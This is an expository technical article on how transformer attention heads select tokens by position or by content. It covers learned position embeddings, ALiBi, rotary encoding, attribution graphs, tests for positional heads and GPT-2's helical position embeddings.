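# Position-driven attention in language models: previous-token heads, counting and ordering, and how feature attribution accounts for them

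## How an attention score is computed and where position enters it

In position-driven attention, an attention head in a language model selects tokens by their place in the text, such as the previous token, the tenth token after a line break, or the second name in a list. Attention heads are components of the transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all current large language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. Most of its components process one token at a time, but attention heads move information between tokens. A large model has many heads. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, has 1,152. Some heads respond mainly to the meaning of tokens, some mainly to their position, and many to both.

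The distinction matters in interpretability, which tries to explain a network's output from its internal computation. Researchers can now break a model's internal state into many features, each usually standing for something a person can name. They can then explain why a head attends from one token to another by listing which features on the two tokens matched. Such a list works well when attention depends on content, meaning whatever the internal state holds about a token other than its position. How well it works for position depends on how position enters the calculation, which differs between models.

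### One head, one sentence

In the example sentence "The cat sat down", we treat each word as one token. The model keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats it as a communication channel. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in, so at any depth the vector equals the token's initial embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers.

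Write $x_i$ for the residual vector at position $i$. A head multiplies $x_i$ by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, and multiplies the vector $x_j$ of each candidate token by another matrix $W_K$ to get a key. The dot product of query and key is the attention score:

$$s_{ij} = q_i^\top k_j = (W_Q\, x_i)^\top (W_K\, x_j)$$

The two weight matrices combine into a single one, the QK matrix $M = W_Q^\top W_K$, which turns the score into $x_i^\top M x_j$. Implementations also divide the score by the square root of the head's dimension, a constant that theoretical accounts usually drop. The score is linear in each of the two vectors separately, so if either vector is a sum of parts, the score is the sum of the scores computed from each part. Most attempts to decompose attention rely on this property.

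Next, a causal mask removes every key to the right of the query, because the model may not use text it has yet to predict. The softmax then exponentiates the remaining scores and divides each result by their total to give attention weights that sum to one. Suppose a head at "sat" gives a score of 1 to "The", 5 to "cat" and 1 to "sat" itself. The mask removes "down", and the weights come to about 0.02, 0.96 and 0.02. If the same head also attends from "cat" to "The" and from "down" to "sat", and follows this pattern in other sentences with different words, it is a previous-token head.

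The weights depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of 101, 105 and 101 would give the same three weights, so any part of a score that depends on the query alone does not affect them.

What the head takes from "cat" is a separate matter. It multiplies $x_j$ by a value matrix $W_V$ and an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the weighted sum to the residual stream at the query position:

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

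where $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight. The product $W_O W_V$ is the OV circuit. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two halves separate cleanly: the QK matrix settles which token the head attends to, and the OV circuit settles what the head copies from it. After this step the vector at "sat" contains a trace of "cat", and later layers can use it.

The score $x_i^\top M x_j$ depends on the positions $i$ and $j$ only through the vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$. If the vectors entering the first layer encoded only word identity, the score from "sat" to "cat" would be the same at any distance, and no head in that layer could single out the previous token. Model designers therefore have to add position information somewhere.

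### Position added to the token

OpenAI's GPT-2 supplies it at the bottom. The model has one trained vector $p_i$ for each of its 1,024 positions, a learned position embedding, and adds it to the token's own embedding $t_i$ before the first layer. The first-layer score then expands into four terms:

$$(t_i + p_i)^\top M (t_j + p_j) = t_i^\top M t_j + t_i^\top M p_j + p_i^\top M t_j + p_i^\top M p_j$$

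The token–token term depends only on the two tokens, and the position–position term only on their positions. A previous-token head in this layer can get its pattern from the position–position term if that term is large whenever $j = i - 1$. The two mixed terms could make a head attend more strongly from commas to the opening of a text (token–position), for example, or from late positions to nouns (position–token).

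Designers of later schemes modified this expansion directly. *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) reviews half a dozen proposals that replace $p_j$ with a vector for the distance between the tokens, or replace the mixed terms with a trained bias. One reason for dropping the mixed terms came from a study of BERT, an earlier Google model that also adds its positions at the input. *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training* (2020) examined the four terms in BERT and found no strong correlation between words and absolute positions.

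GPT-2's attention score looks similar, with some complications that *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) works through for the first layer. GPT-2 adds a constant bias to each query, which multiplies the key's token and position vectors and adds two terms to the score. A bias on the keys adds the same amount to every score in a row, so it cancels in the softmax. The model also normalises each vector before attention, dividing it by its standard deviation. The standard deviation depends on the token and position vectors together, so even the position–position term depends slightly on the tokens through its denominator.

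Kamoda and colleagues subtracted each of the six terms from the score in turn and measured how much the attention weights changed. In the two heads they plot, both purely positional terms, the token–token term and the bias–token term all matter, while the mixed token–position and position–token terms contribute less. Position and content therefore contribute roughly additively to the score in these heads, which makes their effects easier to separate. However, two heads in the first layer of a small model are limited evidence.

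The expansion is also exact only in that first layer. From the second layer on, $x_i$ includes the outputs of earlier heads and per-token networks, all of which could depend on $p_i$. The vector $x_i$ still contains position information, but no longer as a separate term that an analyst can read off the weights.

### Position inside the score

Other schemes leave the embedding alone and intervene where query meets key. The simplest is ALiBi, short for attention with linear biases, which Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, designed so that a model trained on short texts would keep working on longer ones. Let the offset $\Delta = i - j$ be the number of tokens from the key forward to the query. The score is

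$$s_{ij} = q_i^\top k_j - m\,\Delta$$

with a slope $m$ that the designers fix for each head before training. With eight heads the slopes run 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to 1/256. In the steepest head a token ten places back loses 5 points of score, which cuts its weight relative to an equally good match at the query's own position by a factor of about 150. In the shallowest head it loses 0.04, which is next to nothing.

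ALiBi's attention score is the sum of a content term and a position bias, so the two separate exactly. The bias is highest at $\Delta = 0$, so by itself it favours the current token. An ALiBi head that prefers the previous token has to get that preference from its queries and keys.

GPT-2 learned something like ALiBi's distance penalty from absolute position vectors. ALiBi's penalty $-m(i - j)$ equals $mj - mi$, and $-mi$ is the same for every key, so it cancels in the softmax. The remaining term, $mj$, is a bonus that grows linearly with the key's absolute position. Kamoda and colleagues found that GPT-2's bias–position term has roughly this shape.

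Rotary position encoding (RoPE) is the dominant scheme in modern language models, according to *TriAttention* (2026), a paper on compressing the memory that models use in long reasoning. Su and colleagues derived it from the requirement that the score depend only on the two tokens and the offset between them. Their solution splits the query and the key into pairs of dimensions and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. In pair $r$, it rotates the query's arrow by the angle $i\theta_r$ and the key's arrow by $j\theta_r$, then takes the dot product as usual. Rotating both arrows by the same angle leaves their dot product unchanged, so position affects the score only through the difference between the two angles, $\Delta\theta_r$.

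Each pair turns at its own speed. In the standard version, the fastest pair turns by 1 radian per token and the slowest by about 1/10,000 of a radian (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024, *Round and Round We Go!*). The fastest pair completes a full turn in a little over six tokens, while the slowest takes tens of thousands.

Multiplied out, the rotary score is a sum over pairs. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Encoding via Token-Aware Phase Attention*, write it in a form equivalent to this one:

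$$s_{ij} = \sum_r \left[ A_r \cos(\Delta\theta_r) + B_r \sin(\Delta\theta_r) \right]$$

$$A_r = q_1 k_1 + q_2 k_2, \qquad B_r = q_1 k_2 - q_2 k_1$$

where $q_1, q_2$ and $k_1, k_2$ are the two coordinates of the unrotated query and key in pair $r$. The cosines and sines depend on the offset alone. The coefficients $A_r$ and $B_r$ depend on the residual vectors, which is to say mostly on content.

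For example, take a single pair with $\theta = 1$ and a query of (1, 0). A key of (1, 0) gives $A = 1$ and $B = 0$, so its score is $\cos\Delta$, which is 1.00 at offset 0, 0.54 at offset 1 and −0.42 at offset 2. A key of (0, 1) gives $A = 0$ and $B = 1$, so its score is $\sin\Delta$, which is 0.00, 0.84 and 0.91 at the same offsets. Moving a token farther away can therefore raise or lower its score, depending on what the token is.

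So the rotary score has no purely positional term. It multiplies position and content, whereas ALiBi adds them. *LLM Biases* (2026) likewise concludes from the algebra that, because the amplitude and phase of each pair vary with content, a clean positional factor is hard to isolate and the encoding in its general form need not favour recent or early tokens.

Wang and colleagues split the rotary score into its mean over queries and keys, which they call the intrinsic distance bias, and a remainder that averages to zero. A mean of this kind, plotted against the offset, is the head's positional kernel. Whether the kernel varies with the offset depends on the model. Su and colleagues had argued that rotary scores decay with distance. Barbero and colleagues objected that this argument assumes constant, aligned queries and keys, and proved that for random ones centred on zero the expected score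 is zero at every offset. Wang and colleagues derive a preference for near tokens over far ones, but only if a weighted average of the $A_r$ stays above zero. They found that it did across 1,000 sampled pairs of positions in a trained model of 7 billion parameters.

The dispute therefore depends on whether queries and keys in trained models have a large constant part. In many heads they do. *TriAttention* measured them before rotation in Qwen3-8B and found them clustered around centres that barely change with position or subject matter. On a scale where 1 means that all of a head's vectors point the same way, about 90% of heads exceeded 0.95. Putting the two centres into the rotary formula in place of the actual query and key gives a curve that depends only on the offset, and the paper compared this curve with real scores at offsets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The correlation was 0.72 for the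 first head and averaged above 0.5 over the heads of each of three models. A correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variance, so in a typical head the offset has a real effect on the score, but content still determines much of it. *Why Attention Patterns Exist* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a compatible result by deriving diagonal attention patterns, which appear when a head attends at a fixed offset, from queries and keys that hardly change from one token to the next.

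These centres pose a problem for anyone looking for position in the residual stream, because a centre is the same at every token and so contains no information about a token's position. The preference for certain offsets appears only after the rotation acts on the centre.

In RoPE and ALiBi, position affects which token a head attends to. Press and colleagues point out that both methods act on queries and keys but never on values, so the output of an attention layer contains no explicit position information.

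### Features, and why attribution graphs freeze attention

The individual coordinates of a residual vector are poor units of explanation, because rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore train a sparse dictionary, such as a sparse autoencoder, which expresses each vector as the sum of a few active directions from a very large set, a constant bias, and an error term for whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct. These directions are called features. A typical feature is active on the word "Aunt", or on first names, and inactive nearly everywhere else.

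*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used features to draw attribution graphs, which trace how a model arrived at a particular output. The feature dictionary, a cross-layer transcoder, replaces the per-token networks between the attention layers. For Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, it had up to 30 million features. The nodes of a graph are the features active on the prompt, the input tokens, the candidate outputs and the dictionary's errors. An edge between two features gives the direct effect of the first on the second, which is the first feature's activation multiplied by a connecting weight. The edges into a feature add up to its total input, before its activation threshold is applied, so each edge can be called a contribution to that input.

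Such sums work only if the effects are linear, and attention is not linear. The score multiplies two residual vectors together, and the softmax makes every weight depend on every score in the row. Ameisen and colleagues therefore freeze the attention weights, which means they run the model once on the prompt, record the weights, and treat them as constants from then on. When $a_{ij}$ is constant, the formula for $h_i$ above is linear in $x_j$, so doubling the "cat" feature doubles its direct effect at "sat". They freeze the denominators of the normalisation steps for the same reason. The idea of freezing attention goes back to Elhage and colleagues, who presented it as a thought experiment in which one runs a model twice and reuses the first run's attention patterns in the second.

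A frozen graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph consists almost entirely of a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, and it doesn't show why the heads attended to "Sally" rather than to "visiting". Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph connects the answer "B" to the "B" in the list of options but omits the step at which the model identified 1945 as correct. The paper reports that this omission makes the graphs essentially useless for many prompts.

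The gap is largest for heads that attend by position. A previous-token head is distinguished by its attention pattern, and the method holds that pattern fixed. The graph would show "cat" contributing to "sat", but not that the head attends to "cat" because it is one token back.

### Three routes from position to score

The natural fix is to break the score itself into features. Because $x_i^\top M x_j$ is linear in each vector, it is a sum of one term for every pair of a query-side and a key-side feature, plus terms for bias and error. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) uses this decomposition in a method called QK attribution. What these terms can show about position depends on which of three ways position entered the score.

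In some models, such as GPT-2, the residual stream contains a position vector. A dictionary trained on that stream could learn position features, whose activity depends mainly on a token's position. If it does, the position–position term can appear in the list as pairs of these features. Whether dictionaries do learn them is an empirical question.

Position may instead act only inside the score, through ALiBi's penalty or RoPE's rotation. Nothing in $x_i$ or $x_j$ then corresponds to it. Kamath and colleagues note that under rotary encoding, positional information absent from the residual stream influences the score. ALiBi's penalty is a single known number per offset, so an analyst can add it to the list of feature-pair contributions as one more term. RoPE's rotation changes the weight of every feature pair, so the same two features may raise the score at one offset and lower it at another.

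The remaining way for position to enter the score is through earlier layers, which can compute something about position or order and write it into the residual stream as a feature. A previous-token head is the simplest example. After it copies information from "cat" to "sat", the vector at "sat" records that the preceding word was "cat", and a later head can match on that. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition because the earlier head's output enters the later head's keys. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Kamath and colleagues found features on "Sally" for "last token was Aunt". A head that uses such a feature depends on word order, but its score is still an ordinary match between features, which a list of feature pairs can show in full.

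Absolute position can enter the score this way even in a model with no position encoding, because the causal mask gives later tokens more keys to attend to. Suppose only the first token carries a marker, and a head spreads its attention evenly. The head then writes the marker at full strength at position 1, half strength at position 2 and one hundredth at position 100, which provides a usable position signal that fades with distance. Barbero and colleagues cite a general proof that transformers could recover absolute position from the mask, but they doubt its practical relevance because the proof relies on the theorem that a large enough network can approximate almost any function.

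A model can use several of these routes for one behaviour, and an explanation can easily capture one and miss another, as in the Aunt Sally case. The "last token was Aunt" feature is present because certain heads copied "Aunt" forward by one token. When Kamath and colleagues split those heads' scores into feature pairs, the leading terms matched "first name" on the query side with "title preceding name" on the key side. But an "Uncle" before a name earlier in the passage would match too, and the features alone do little to favour the nearer title. Kamath and colleagues note that they left position out at this step. The routes differ in how much of a head's use of position a list of feature pairs can show, and in what must be added to explain the rest.

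## How to test whether a head attends by position or by content

A head's attention pattern on one text rarely shows why it attends where it does. If a head attends from "sat" to "cat" in "The cat sat down", the reason may be that "cat" is the previous token or that it is the subject of the verb. To tell which, an analyst has to change either the position or the content while keeping the other fixed.

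### Averaging over content

The easiest test is to run the model on many unrelated texts, or on random tokens, and average a head's scores at each offset. Because the content differs from text to text, its effect mostly averages out, leaving an estimate of the positional kernel. On random tokens, a previous-token head still shows a peak at offset 1, but a head that attends to grammatical subjects has none to attend to.

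Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, ran this test on heads that concentrate their attention at one fixed offset. The pattern persisted in Gemma-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, which all use rotary encoding, when they replaced real prompts with random ones. In Qwen2.5-7B the offsets included 0, 1 and 2 and some above 500. The queries and keys of these heads are tightly clustered, like those in Qwen3-8B, so the rotation accounts for almost all of the variation in the score.

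In a model that adds position to the token, an analyst can compute the kernel more directly. Alex Gibson showed how in *Positional kernels of attention heads*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong. Suppose that a head's key at position $j$ is a sum $P_j + E_j$, where $P_j$ depends only on the position and $E_j$ only on the content. In the softmax the sum becomes a product:

$$a_{ij} \propto e^{q_i^\top P_j} \cdot e^{q_i^\top E_j}$$

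Gibson's kernel is the first factor, rescaled to sum to one over the positions. A companion post, *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2*, describes it as the attention pattern the head would show if every token in the text were identical. *The Case for Translation-Invariant Self-Attention in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2021) had used a similar method on ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, replacing each word embedding with the average one.

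In GPT-2's first layer, position and content can be separated almost exactly. Only the normalisation step mixes them, and Gibson's approximation of that step typically shifts about 5% of the attention to other tokens. For later layers, Gibson averaged the keys at each position over about 500 samples of web text, assuming that the average content is the same at every position.

In the first layer of GPT-2 small, three of the twelve heads attend within a few tokens, seven have kernels that decay slowly with distance, and two have kernels that are close to uniform. The kernel shapes depend only weakly on the query.

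Earlier research classed heads 1, 5 and 10 of the first layer together as duplicate-token heads, which attend to earlier copies of the current token, but their kernels differ. Because the two factors multiply, when two copies match equally well and the kernel is four times as high at one of them, that copy gets four times the attention. Heads 1 and 10 have decaying kernels, so they attend more to nearby copies, while head 5 attends almost equally to copies at any distance. Gibson suggests that heads 1 and 10 serve local grammar and that head 5 detects repeats far back in the text, but does not test this.

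Gibson compared whole models by reducing each kernel to one number, the effective token count, which is one divided by the sum of the squared kernel values. A kernel spread evenly over $m$ tokens has a count of $m$, and one with 96% of its weight on a single token has a count of about 1.1. Three known induction heads in GPT-2's sixth layer have nearly uniform kernels. Induction heads continue a repeated sequence by finding the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one, so distance is of little use in finding it.

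Attention to the first token can hide a head's kernel. Many heads attend there when nothing matches their query, and researchers call such a token an attention sink. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) attributes the sink to the constant bias added to GPT-2's queries. The positional part of the first token's key points in nearly the same direction as this bias, while the corresponding part at other positions points away from it. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) found that sinks in Mistral-7B, a rotary model, receive 60% of attention on average and 84% in one early layer.

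A kernel that includes the sink is mostly a spike at the start of the text. If the analyst plots the kernel against offset, the spike spreads across the plot because its offset differs for each query. Gibson therefore drops roughly the first five positions and rescales the rest. Oskin excludes more: the first 64 positions, all newlines, and any token that receives more than 5% of the attention in a passage. These exclusions could also remove real positional behaviour, since they would hide a head that attends to the last line break.

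Another problem with random tokens is that they are unlike anything in the training data. A content head may attend to nearby tokens only when it finds no match, so its kernel on random text would not show how it attends when real text contains a match. A head may also use a position that earlier layers computed from the content, such as the number of the current sentence. Random text has no sentences, so this head would seem to ignore position. For this reason Gibson treats kernels in later layers only as a heuristic.

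### Moving the same content to another offset

A more direct test keeps the content the same and changes its distance from the attending token. When "The cat sat down" becomes "The cat quietly sat down", a previous-token head at "sat" switches from "cat" to "quietly", while a head that attends to the subject still attends to "cat". Adding filler between list items is a similar test, because it changes an item's token position but not its place in the list. However, the added tokens also compete for attention, and earlier layers copy information from them into the vectors of later tokens.

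Changing the position indices avoids both problems. In a rotary model, an analyst can take queries and keys that the model has already computed and rotate them as if they were at different positions. *Hybrid Latent Attention for Looped Language Models* (2026) does this with prompts of 2,048 tokens. It moves the last 256 queries $D$ tokens later and leaves the keys in place, so every offset grows by $D$ and no vector changes before rotation. The paper uses this shift to check a method for compressing attention, but it would also separate heads that attend by position from heads that attend by content. With $D = 50$, no key remains at offset 1, so a previous-token head loses its target, while a head that depends only on content still attends to the same tokens.

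Shifting every position index by the same amount is an easier test, and it can show that a model depends on absolute position. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) compares eight models on text numbered from 0 and on the same text numbered from 16, 64 or 256. The shift changed between 14% and 87% of the top predictions in the four models with learned position embeddings, and at most 0.038% in the four rotary models, where all the changed predictions were near-ties. The test can't distinguish a previous-token head from a content head in a rotary model, because a uniform shift leaves the offsets between tokens unchanged.

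### Swapping blocks of text

Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, turned the idea of moving content into a definition. They fix the query and let the earlier tokens trade places. Write $S(k, j)$ for the score that the content of token $k$ gets when it stands at position $j$, so that $S(j, j)$ is the score in the original text. The head acts positionally on that text if

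$$S(k, j) = S(j, j) \quad \text{for all } j, k,$$

which means that a position keeps its score whatever content moves into it. The head acts symbolically if

$$S(j, k) = S(j, j) \quad \text{for all } j, k,$$

which means that content keeps its score wherever it goes. Both properties belong to a head on a particular input. A head with no position encoding acts symbolically on every input. A rotary head acts positionally on any input where all the earlier keys are identical before rotation, and the tightly clustered keys of many trained heads come close to this.

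Real heads satisfy neither equation exactly, so Urrutia and colleagues built a graded measure. They divide a prompt into blocks and record the average attention weight in each, then swap two blocks and record the weights again. If blocks $i$ and $j$ had weights $(d_i, d_j)$ before the swap and $(d'_i, d'_j)$ after it, the positional score is the cosine similarity between $(d'_i, d'_j)$ and $(d_i, d_j)$. The symbolic score is the cosine similarity between $(d'_i, d'_j)$ and $(d_j, d_i)$. They average both scores over many swaps, giving more weight to swaps between blocks that had very different attention weights.

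Urrutia and colleagues used prompts that listed 256 people and their favourite colours, with lines such as "Alice likes the color Red", and ended with a question about one of them. Each line was a block, and the swaps involved nine evenly spaced lines. In Gemma 2 2B, heads in early layers tended to score high on position and heads in late layers high on content, and the two scores were negatively correlated. They also applied the measure to four small models from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen2 families.

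They take the negative correlation as strong evidence that the two behaviours exclude each other. But some of the correlation comes from the measure itself. When a head's attention to two blocks is very unequal, the weights after a swap can't resemble both the original pair and the reversed pair. When the weights are closer to equal, the measure separates the behaviours poorly. A purely positional head that attends to two blocks in the ratio 3 to 2 gets a positional score of 1 when the blocks are swapped, but also a symbolic score of 0.92. At 9 to 1, the symbolic score falls to 0.22.

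The scores also depended on which line the question asked about. When the model had to find the colour on the first line, most heads looked symbolic. As the target moved down the list, the balance shifted gradually toward positional behaviour, although the heads and the prompt format stayed the same.

Other evidence also suggests that heads change role with context. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined the ten features most associated with each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and found that the features were all closely related in only 14 heads. It estimates that about 90% of the heads perform at least two tasks. A test that uses a single kind of text, such as a list of colours, can therefore reveal one role of a head and miss another.

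### Dividing up the variance

To measure how much position matters, an analyst can split the variation in a head's attention scores into effects of position and content. The analyst should first subtract the mean from each row of scores, since this does not change the attention weights. The average score at each offset then gives the effect of position, and the average for each kind of content gives the effect of content. The remainder is the interaction, which depends on the particular combination of position and content. Each part's share of the total variance measures its importance.

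Under rotary encoding, the interaction between position and content can be the largest source of variation in a head's scores. The earlier example of a single rotating pair had two keys, one whose score fell over offsets 0, 1 and 2 and one whose score rose. Offset alone accounts for 12% of the variance in those six scores, the choice of key for 4%, and the interaction for the other 84%. An analysis that reported only the separate effects would make the head look almost random. One way to avoid this is to hold the content fixed, as *LLM Biases* does in a theoretical comparison of two identical keys at different distances.

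One can also separate position from content in the residual stream before computing any scores. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, averaged the residual vectors at each position over 6,400 texts to get the positional part. Subtracting this average from a residual vector leaves the content part, and the attention score again expands into four terms, now at any layer. In three GPT-2 attention patterns related to induction, the position–position term produced attention to neighbouring tokens, and the content–content term produced attention to identical tokens and the tokens after them. The positional averages also kept their general shape on unfamiliar data, including random tokens in BLOOM, a model that uses ALiBi.

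This method suits models that store position in the residual stream. Song and Zhong compared the positional part with the whole set of vectors and measured scores of 0.76 to 0.84 for GPT-2, but only 0.07 to 0.21 for Llama 2, which uses rotary position embeddings. Most of the effect of distance in Llama 2 arises later, in the rotation, so splitting the residual vectors would miss it.

Position and content are also correlated in ordinary text, because some words usually appear next to each other, so an analysis can credit content with part of the effect of position. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) predicts each head's output from its average attention between pairs of vocabulary items, ignoring the tokens' positions, and ranks the heads by how far they depart from that prediction. The highest-ranked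 heads included positional heads, heads that track content, and heads already known for learning from examples in the prompt. A large departure therefore shows that a head responds to something besides word identity, which may not be position.

### Reading the weights alone

All of these tests require running the model on some text, and the choice of text affects the answer. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, proposes a measure for rotary models that needs no text. At offset $\Delta$ a rotary head in effect uses the matrix $M(\Delta) = W_Q^\top R(\Delta) W_K$, where $R(\Delta)$ is the rotation for that offset. At offset 0 there is no rotation, and this is the ordinary QK matrix. Bento's quantity $\rho$ measures how far the matrix moves from that starting point:

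$$\rho = \operatorname*{mean}_{\Delta = 1, 2, 4, 8, \ldots} \frac{\lVert M(\Delta) - M(0) \rVert^2}{\lVert M(0) \rVert^2}$$

Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Each offset is twice the previous one, up to the length of the context, because the speeds of the rotating pairs are also spaced by a constant factor. A head that relies on the slowest pairs has a $\rho$ near zero, since those pairs hardly turn. Bento calls $\rho$ an invariant because certain changes to the query and key weights that leave every score unchanged also leave $\rho$ unchanged.

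If $\rho$ is exactly zero, the score does not depend on any of the sampled offsets, whatever the input. A high $\rho$ means the head could respond to position, but it may not do so on a given text, and Bento describes $\rho$ as a measure of capacity, not usage. The kernel depends heavily on which queries and keys the head receives, and these can't be known from the weights alone.

Bento tested $\rho$ on induction heads, which should have low $\rho$ because they match content. In four models, he compared $\rho$ with an induction score measured on repeated random sequences.

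| Model | Rank correlation of ρ with induction score | Where the ten strongest induction heads lie, by ρ |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | lowest 14% of heads |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | lowest 30% |

The relationship is clear, but $\rho$ would make a poor detector of induction heads. Mistral-7B has 1,024 heads, so the lowest 30% contains about 300 candidates for ten induction heads. Bento concludes that a low $\rho$ is necessary for induction but not sufficient. The results also cover only the content end of the scale, so they do not show whether the heads with the highest $\rho$ attend by position, which someone looking for previous-token heads would need to know.

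Bento also used $\rho$ to choose which heads to alter with YaRN, a method that extends a model's context by changing its rotary frequencies. When he applied YaRN only to the half of Mistral-7B's heads with the highest $\rho$, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on short texts rose from 7.6 to 12.9, compared with 19.4 when he altered every head. $\rho$ applies only to rotary models, and Bento tested it on models without bias terms, up to 7 billion parameters.

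Measures based on a head's weights generally don't carry over from one position scheme to another. Li (2026) found in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* that the QK matrices of the strongest previous-token heads look strongly rotational in rotary models but resemble those of content heads in models with learned positions or ALiBi.

### Whether a head can do both

Urrutia and colleagues prove that a head cannot be both positional and symbolic unless it attends uniformly. Their theorem shows that the variance of the head's scores over the earlier tokens of a text is at most the sum of two averages. The first is the mean squared change in score when different content moves into a position, which is zero for a positional head. The second is the mean squared change when content moves to a different position, which is zero for a symbolic head.

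The proof picks two earlier tokens $j$ and $k$ at random and goes from the score of $j$ to the score of $k$ in two steps. Putting the content of $k$ at position $j$ changes the score from $S(j, j)$ to $S(k, j)$. Moving that content to position $k$ changes the score to $S(k, k)$. If both changes are small for most pairs, most scores are nearly equal, and the softmax spreads attention evenly.

Suppose that "The" at position 1 scores 1 and "cat" at position 2 scores 5. If "The" moves to position 2, a positional head gives it 5 and a symbolic head gives it 1. But a head could also give it 3. If "cat" at position 1 also scores 3, then position and content each contribute a difference of 2, and the head is an even mixture. The variance of the original scores is 4 and the two averages in the theorem are 2 each, so the limit holds with equality. The theorem therefore rules out a head that is both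 purely positional and purely symbolic, but it allows mixtures in any proportion, however sharp the attention. Any ALiBi head that adds a content match to its distance penalty is such a mixture.

Experiments by Urrutia and colleagues on rotary frequencies support this. They split each head of Gemma 2 2B into its 128 rotating pairs and scored each pair as if it were a separate head. Slow pairs behaved symbolically and moderately fast pairs positionally, while some of the fastest pairs scored high on both measures and attended nearly uniformly, as the theorem predicts. One whole head in the middle of the model also scored high on both measures. Most of the magnitude of its vectors was in the slow pairs, but some was in intermediate ones, so the head combined a symbolic part with a positional part.

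To test whether frequency causes the behaviour, Urrutia and colleagues trained small transformers with one layer, one head and one rotating pair, at ten speeds from no rotation to a full turn over the 33-token sequence. One task was to return the symbol at a stated position, which they prove a symbolic head cannot do. The other task, retrieval, was to return the number attached to a given symbol, which a simple positional head cannot do. Models with very slow rotation failed the position task, and models with fast rotation did badly at retrieval. Accuracy was lowest for answers in the middle of the sequence when rotation was too slow for the position task, and highest there when rotation was too fast for retrieval. This is causal evidence only for the small models, because in Gemma the researchers observed which frequencies went with which behaviour but did not control them.

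A further task needed both positional and symbolic attention. A symbol could occur twice with different numbers, and the model had to return the number from the later occurrence. Urrutia and colleagues prove that no simple head can solve this by purely positional or symbolic behaviour, then construct a head that solves it with two pairs. One pair does not rotate and adds a large score for a matching symbol. The other rotates slowly and adds a small bonus for recency, so the later match scores higher. In training, models with one pair failed and models with two succeeded, provided the second pair did not rotate too fast.

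Most heads in larger models seem to use both position and content. Oskin sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B, on passages from four novels, into twelve operations, such as attending to the previous token or to an earlier copy of the current word. After excluding sinks, he found one nearly pure head, 18 mixed heads and 1,005 diffuse ones. The previous token was the leading target of 214 heads, but in the median head the leading operation received only 23% of the attention. These numbers depend on how finely he divided the operations. When he merged them into four families, 191 heads counted as nearly pure local heads. He did not test what caused the attention, so some attention to the previous token may come from a content match. A head may even require both a position and a content match. For example, Barbero and colleagues identified an "apostrophe head" that attends to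 the previous token when that token is an apostrophe.

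## Previous-token heads in models with learned position embeddings

In GPT-2, a previous-token head has to turn the query's position vector $p_i$ into something that matches $p_{i-1}$ better than it matches any other key. The most direct way is a lookup table. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), a paper on an alternative to attention, sketches a head of this kind, in which the query at position $i$ is the vector $p_{i-1}$ and each key is its own token's position vector. If all position vectors had length 1 and were perpendicular to each other, the matrix

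$$M = \sum_k p_k\, p_{k-1}^\top$$

would give the previous token a score of 1 and every other token a score of 0.

Training can produce such a table, at least in a simplified setting. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) analyses a two-layer model whose first layer uses only positions in its queries and keys. Once the second layer has learned its part of the task, one gradient step on the first layer's key weights, which start at zero, produces roughly this table if the vocabulary is large.

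GPT-2 small can't store an exact table matching each position to the one before it. Its 1,024 position vectors have only 768 dimensions, so they can't all be perpendicular. Each head also works in only 64 dimensions, which limits its QK matrix to rank 64, and an exact table would need rank 1,023. The head needs a single rule that works for every position, which the shape of the learned position vectors makes possible.

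### One step back as a rotation

*GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix* (Adam Yedidia, 2023) reported that three dimensions hold 90% of the variance in GPT-2 small's position embeddings, and that the vectors trace a helix in those dimensions. Of nine GPT-2 models, four from OpenAI and five from Stanford, all but GPT-2 XL show the helix clearly. *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* also found a helix in a much smaller model, with the first and last positions as outliers.

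*Simply reverse engineering gpt2 small layer 0 part 1* reports that some coordinates of the position embeddings rise or fall almost linearly with position, while others look like sine waves with different phases and a period of 512 tokens, half the context window. The waves form a circle, and the linear coordinates stretch it along an axis into a helix. The same small rotation and shift lead from any position on the helix to the next, so one matrix can serve all positions. It is unclear why training produces this shape.

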